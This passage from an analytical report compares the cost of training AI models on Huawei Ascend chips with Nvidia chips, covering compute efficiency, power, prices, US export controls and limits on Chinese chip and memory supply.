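Checking the fast versions then becomes the harder problem. Costa and colleagues used Volta, a program that can prove that two GPU kernels perform the same calculation. When they accepted only kernels that the original Volta could prove correct, their 16-bit matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200 fell from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed, because Volta did not support the newest instructions. Extending Volta to cover most of their kernels increased the code that users must trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines. Volta works on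 PTX, so a similar proof for an Ascend kernel would need a new model of Ascend's instructions, memories and synchronisation flags.

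## What moving training off Nvidia costs, and whether software or chip supply is the limit

AI agents can do some of the work of rewriting kernels, but a team that moves its training from Nvidia to Ascend also gets slower chips, uses more electricity and has less freedom in designing its models. Better compilers reduce only some of these problems. US export controls may also leave the team unable to buy enough chips of either kind.

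### Peak speeds of the current chips

Sun and colleagues' MFU figures imply a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s for each of the 910C's two dies. Huawei's own figure is higher. Lockwood's reference page on Ascend specifications lists up to 300 PFLOP/s for a 384-chip system, or about 781 TFLOP/s per chip and 391 per die. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the same total and specifies 16-bit arithmetic.

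Both figures could be right, because Sun and colleagues may have had a slower version of the chip. A die with 24 cube cores, each doing 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, reaches 354 TFLOP/s at a clock speed of 1.8 GHz and 391 TFLOP/s at just under 2 GHz. The calculations below use 781 TFLOP/s.

The specifications in the next table come from Lockwood and the research group Epoch AI. The prices for Huawei's chips come from Reuters, which got them from unnamed sources in September 2026. The B300's price is Epoch AI's approximate figure.

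| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 781 | 3.2 | Above 110,000 yuan (about $16,400) |
| Ascend 950DT, fastest version | 547 | 4 | Above 250,000 yuan (about $37,300) |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | Similar to the 950DT | – |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 8 | About $40,000 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, is slower in 16-bit arithmetic than the 910C it replaces. Epoch AI notes that Huawei reduced each die from about 665 to 400 mm², probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. The 950DT makes up for this by natively supporting 8-bit floating point, which the 910C does not. In that format it reaches 1,034 TFLOP/s, about half the H100's 1,979. A team that moves from the 910C to the 950DT therefore gains peak speed only if its model trains well with 8-bit numbers.

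Comparisons that show a larger gap usually use 4-bit arithmetic, which developers still use mostly for inference. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic and 4.1 times as fast in 16-bit. Epoch AI expects the 4-bit gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation, but that figure seems to compare Nvidia's new chips with the 950. Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its original schedule. It aims to make the 960 twice as fast as the 950, which would roughly halve the projected gap.

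### One training run on both platforms

Take a model like Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens. The run needs 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations, leaving out attention. The time it takes is:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × 3,600)

| Millions of chip-hours at an MFU of | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 17.9 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
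| Ascend 950DT, 16-bit | 25.6 | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 14.2 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

The large mixture-of-experts runs on Ascend described earlier had MFUs of about 17 to 34%. Nobody has published a matching run on Nvidia chips, so the 40% for Nvidia in the next table is an assumption. The table divides Ascend's extra chip-hours into those that would disappear if the 910C also reached 40% and those that would remain because of its lower peak:

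| Comparison | Extra chip-hours on Ascend | From lower MFU | From lower peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C at 20%, H100 at 40% | 10.8 million | 83% | 17% |
| 910C at 30%, H100 at 40% | 4.9 million | 61% | 39% |
| 910C at 20%, B300 at 40% | 14.8 million | 60% | 40% |
| 910C at 30%, B300 at 40% | 8.8 million | 34% | 66% |

Lower utilisation accounts for most of the gap with the H100, but hardware accounts for most of the gap with the B300 once the Ascend software is reasonably good. Each factor's share also depends on which disadvantage is removed first, because the two multiply. In the first row, raising the 910C's peak throughput to the H100's level would save 3.8 million chip-hours if the MFU stayed at 20%, but only 1.9 million if it had already risen to 40%.

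Low MFU is also partly a hardware problem. The 910C's weak vector units leave its cube units waiting, however good the compiler is. The network matters too, and Huawei's has an advantage when a model's experts are spread over more than 72 chips. Each GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU NVL72 system can send 900 GB/s to the others but only 100 GB/s to chips outside the system. A 910C can send about 400 GB/s to any of the 383 other chips in a CloudMatrix384.

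ForgeTrain's small test is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In that test, the established library on Ascend reached about 83% of the H100's MFU. If the same ratio held for the large run, the 910C would reach about 33% MFU when the H100 reached 40%, and MFU and peak speed would each account for about half of the gap.

### Power and price

Patel and colleagues estimate that a CloudMatrix384 uses 4.1 times as much power as an NVL72 with Nvidia's GB200 chips, and 2.5 times as much for the same peak speed. Lower MFU on Ascend widens the energy gap. With an MFU of 30% on Ascend and 40% on Nvidia, the run would use about 3.3 times as much energy on Ascend.

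The extra electricity is fairly cheap. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) gives a figure of about 2.17 kW per GPU for Nvidia's B200, including the data centre's overhead. If the B200 has the same 16-bit peak as the B300, the run would use about 7 GWh on Nvidia chips and 22 GWh on Ascend. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kWh, the extra electricity would cost about $1.3 million.

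The chips cost more than the electricity. If each chip's price is spread over four years of continuous use, the run's share would be about $3.6 million on B300s at 40% MFU and $5.6 million on 910Cs at 30%. On 950DTs at 30%, it would be about $18 million in 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly $10 million in 8-bit at the same MFU. These figures leave out servers, networks and buildings. Networks are a significant expense for Huawei's systems, since Lockwood's price of $8.2 million for a CloudMatrix384 is about $21,400 per chip.

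The 950DT looks expensive because its price has risen sharply. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 and found that, per dollar, the B300 offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed and the same memory bandwidth. At the price Reuters reported, the B300 offers 6.3 times as much speed and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Reuters attributes the increase in price to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside the processor. Chinese buyers often pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market.

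A well-funded company could afford the extra cost of using 910Cs, but getting enough of them may be harder. Finishing the run in 60 days would take about 8,300 910Cs at an MFU of 30%, compared with about 2,200 B300s at 40%.

### Engineering time and model design

Engineering costs are harder to estimate because companies rarely publish the hours they spend. Meituan, for example, spent three years preparing for LongCat-2.0 but gave no head count.

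If 40 engineers spent a year on the move at $150,000 each, their work would cost $6 million, more than the chip time for the run above. Much of that work would carry over to a run with ten times as many tokens, but the chip time would cost ten times as much. Porting costs are therefore a bigger concern for a small team, while a frontier developer has more reason to worry about MFU and chip supply.

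Moving off Nvidia can also cause delays. When DeepSeek released V4, inference worked on Nvidia chips almost immediately, which Shan and colleagues call "the CUDA moat at work". AMD's MI355X at first produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. AMD's engineers increased throughput more than 100-fold in 26 days, mostly by replacing PyTorch's slow fallback code with proper kernels. This example concerns inference on an AMD chip rather than training on a Chinese one, but it suggests that a skilled team can fix the worst software problems in weeks. Those problems can return when a model uses new operators.

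The constraints on model design, such as those that shaped Xing 4 and Pangu, may be the hardest drawback to measure. If the design that best suits the chip learns slightly less well, the developer gets a weaker model or has to train on more tokens, and MFU captures neither effect. Neither China Telecom nor Huawei has published a full comparison of its chosen design with the best one for an Nvidia chip.

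### The export controls up to November 2026

The controls date from October 7, 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). That document is a later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that manages export controls, and it limits what Chinese factories can produce by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, BIS added controls on HBM, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

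The US government then relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100. In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of sales to US customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and importers paid a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country.

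Beijing also restricted imports. The first H200 deliveries arrived only in August 2026, under Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

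On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products there in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as chief executive on November 23, but The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* predicts little relief for Chinese customers.

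The day before Kress spoke, BIS released a rule on renting chips abroad. Since October 2023, an earlier rule had barred companies from exporting advanced chips to other countries for a Chinese entity, but it did not clearly cover foreign data centres that rented out computing time, so demand moved to Malaysia and its neighbours. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now claims the 2023 rule covered such rentals all along.

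Under the new rule, which took effect on November 19, exporters need a licence for chips that will give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its peak speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has 989 × 16 = 15,824 units, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. At an MFU of 40%, these would take almost 13 months to complete the example run, so the limit allows small experiments without a licence but rules out frontier training.

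The limit applies to linked data centres as a group and to chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing services have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers foreign companies that train models and supply them to Chinese customers.

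This may affect Chinese developers more than the end of H200 shipments does. The Straits Times cites an estimate that overseas data centres provide about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected that capacity to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is about twice the computing power Epoch AI expects from all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026.

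### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Adjusted for peak speed, that would be 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output by that measure would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Many of Huawei's chips are also poorly suited to training:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
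|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably ordinary memory, with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed the 950PR to process prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than other work. Excluding the 950PR, about 500,000 H100 equivalents remain for training and generating answers. The Korean news site OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek alone has announced plans to install 160,000 950DTs. That would be half of the estimated production for 2026.

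HBM is the main bottleneck. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks before the controls took effect, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026, after which domestic production becomes crucial. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in large volumes at the end of November. Huawei does not say who makes the memory for its new chips, so the estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM may be optimistic.

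The shortage appears to have changed Huawei's plans. In September 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* (2025). Epoch AI's estimate is about 170,000 lower.

Processor dies may be scarce too. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C that investigators had examined by April 2025 contained dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei had obtained the wafers for these dies through another company, despite US sanctions. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to replace TSMC's supply. But in November 2026, SMIC was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

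Huawei also has to share SMIC's capacity and Chinese HBM with other chip makers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that Cambricon could meet its target only if SMIC gave it more wafers.

Chinese companies' share of the domestic AI accelerator market would rise even if their output stayed the same, because imports have fallen. The forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* therefore doesn't show that the chip shortage is nearly over. In 2025, about 2.2 million Nvidia chips reached the Chinese market, compared with 812,000 from Huawei.

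### Does CUDA keep developers on Nvidia?

Huang has long argued that the United States should keep selling chips to China. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, said that selling the H200 under conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that developers who use Nvidia chips write CUDA code, which makes it hard for them to switch to other chips.

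The evidence supports the claim about developers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after its run on Ascend failed, and new models still tend to work on Nvidia chips first. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

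That finding also weakens the case for selling chips. If Chinese developers kept using Nvidia hardware despite the ban, legal sales were not needed to keep them on CUDA. Developers may also have preferred Blackwell mainly for its speed, since the B300's peak 16-bit throughput is almost three times the 910C's.

The United States also cannot decide alone how many chips Chinese companies buy, as the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong show. Each time Washington restricts access, it gives Chinese companies another reason to prepare to do without Nvidia.

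A company can also keep using CUDA after it stops buying Nvidia chips. In late November, VietTimes, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Alibaba was training its next models on its own T-Head chips. Alibaba expects to train most of its future models entirely on Chinese chips. T-Head's compiler accepts most CUDA source code, so Alibaba's engineers could keep writing CUDA without buying Nvidia hardware. They would still depend on Nvidia's programming model, but the US government could not cut them off by blocking shipments of Nvidia chips.

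### Is chip supply the limit?

Epoch AI calls HBM "the key bottleneck in Huawei's production". Patel and colleagues sum up China's position as "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". If they are right, better compilers will make little difference to China's total computing power.

The calculation above partly supports this. Raising MFU from 20% to 30% on every Ascend chip would get 50% more useful computation from Huawei's 2026 output. This would in effect raise Huawei's output from just under 4% of Nvidia's to just under 6%, assuming Nvidia's software did not improve. No realistic compiler could close the 25-fold gap between the two companies' output.

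For an individual developer, though, software can matter a lot. The example run needs about 8,300 910Cs, roughly 2% of estimated 2026 output, for 60 days. A large company could probably get that many, and the quality of its software would determine whether the run succeeded and how long it took.

Chip supply becomes the limit for much larger runs. A run with 100 times as much arithmetic and a 90-day deadline would need about 550,000 910Cs at an MFU of 30%, more than Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Even at 40%, it would need about 415,000, compared with about 144,000 B300s at the same MFU.

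Rising prices and long waits also suggest that chip supply is currently the tighter limit. Customers would not wait a year for Ascend chips, or pay up to 50% more than two months earlier, if poor software made the chips useless to most of them. But many buyers want the chips for inference, and the Chinese government is pressing companies to buy domestic ones, so the demand does not prove that developers find Ascend good enough for frontier training.

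### Can scarcity remove the dependence?

Some people in China see the restrictions as an opportunity. An unnamed scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the curbs were "giving us a window period to grow ourselves". Epoch AI similarly argues that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to optimise for Ascend, and that their programs expose weaknesses in CANN and the chips, which Huawei can then fix. Better tools attract more developers, and the cycle repeats.

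According to OhmyNews, if DeepSeek tells Huawei which operations matter most in its models, Huawei can tune those few kernels first, which could work faster than building a full replacement for CUDA. DeepSeek's Ascend libraries and Xing 4 both fit this pattern. China Telecom says it is also now training models with trillions of parameters on Ascend clusters.

The known gains from fitting a model's shape to the chip are modest, about 10 to 15% for Pangu and Xing 4. Better kernels and scheduling have helped much more, but such gains can't continue indefinitely because MFU cannot exceed 100%.

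If joint design produces a model that fits only Ascend chips, its developer depends on Huawei's software and chip production instead of Nvidia's.

Huawei still depends on foreign suppliers, since the 910Cs it can still make in 2026 use foreign memory. Developers can reduce their need for memory bandwidth with smaller number formats or a different form of attention. This makes weaker Chinese memory more useful, but someone still has to manufacture it.

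### What evidence would separate these views

The best test would be to let a Chinese company choose between H200s and enough Ascend chips to give the same peak speed at the same price. If it still chose Nvidia for its next large training run, software or reliability would be the likely reason. Past choices do not show whether software or speed mattered more, because the Nvidia chips were usually both faster and easier to program.

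Data on how heavily companies use their Ascend clusters would also help show whether software or chip supply is the limit. If many chips sat idle while their owners looked for Nvidia capacity abroad, software would be holding training back, whereas full clusters with a queue of training jobs would point to a shortage of chips. Huawei and its customers don't publish this data.

Epoch AI assumes in its model that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If chip supply is the main limit, the number and size of training runs on Chinese chips should grow as HBM production does. If production rises but training doesn't, software or manufacturing quality is probably the obstacle.

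The second model and chip will be more informative about joint design than the first. China Telecom could report how many engineer-months it needs to move Xing 4's successor from the 910C to the 950DT, and how the MFU changes. If each generation takes less work and reaches a good MFU sooner, the cycle that Epoch AI describes is working. Comparing model quality with the same data and number of operations would show whether designing a model for the chip makes it worse.
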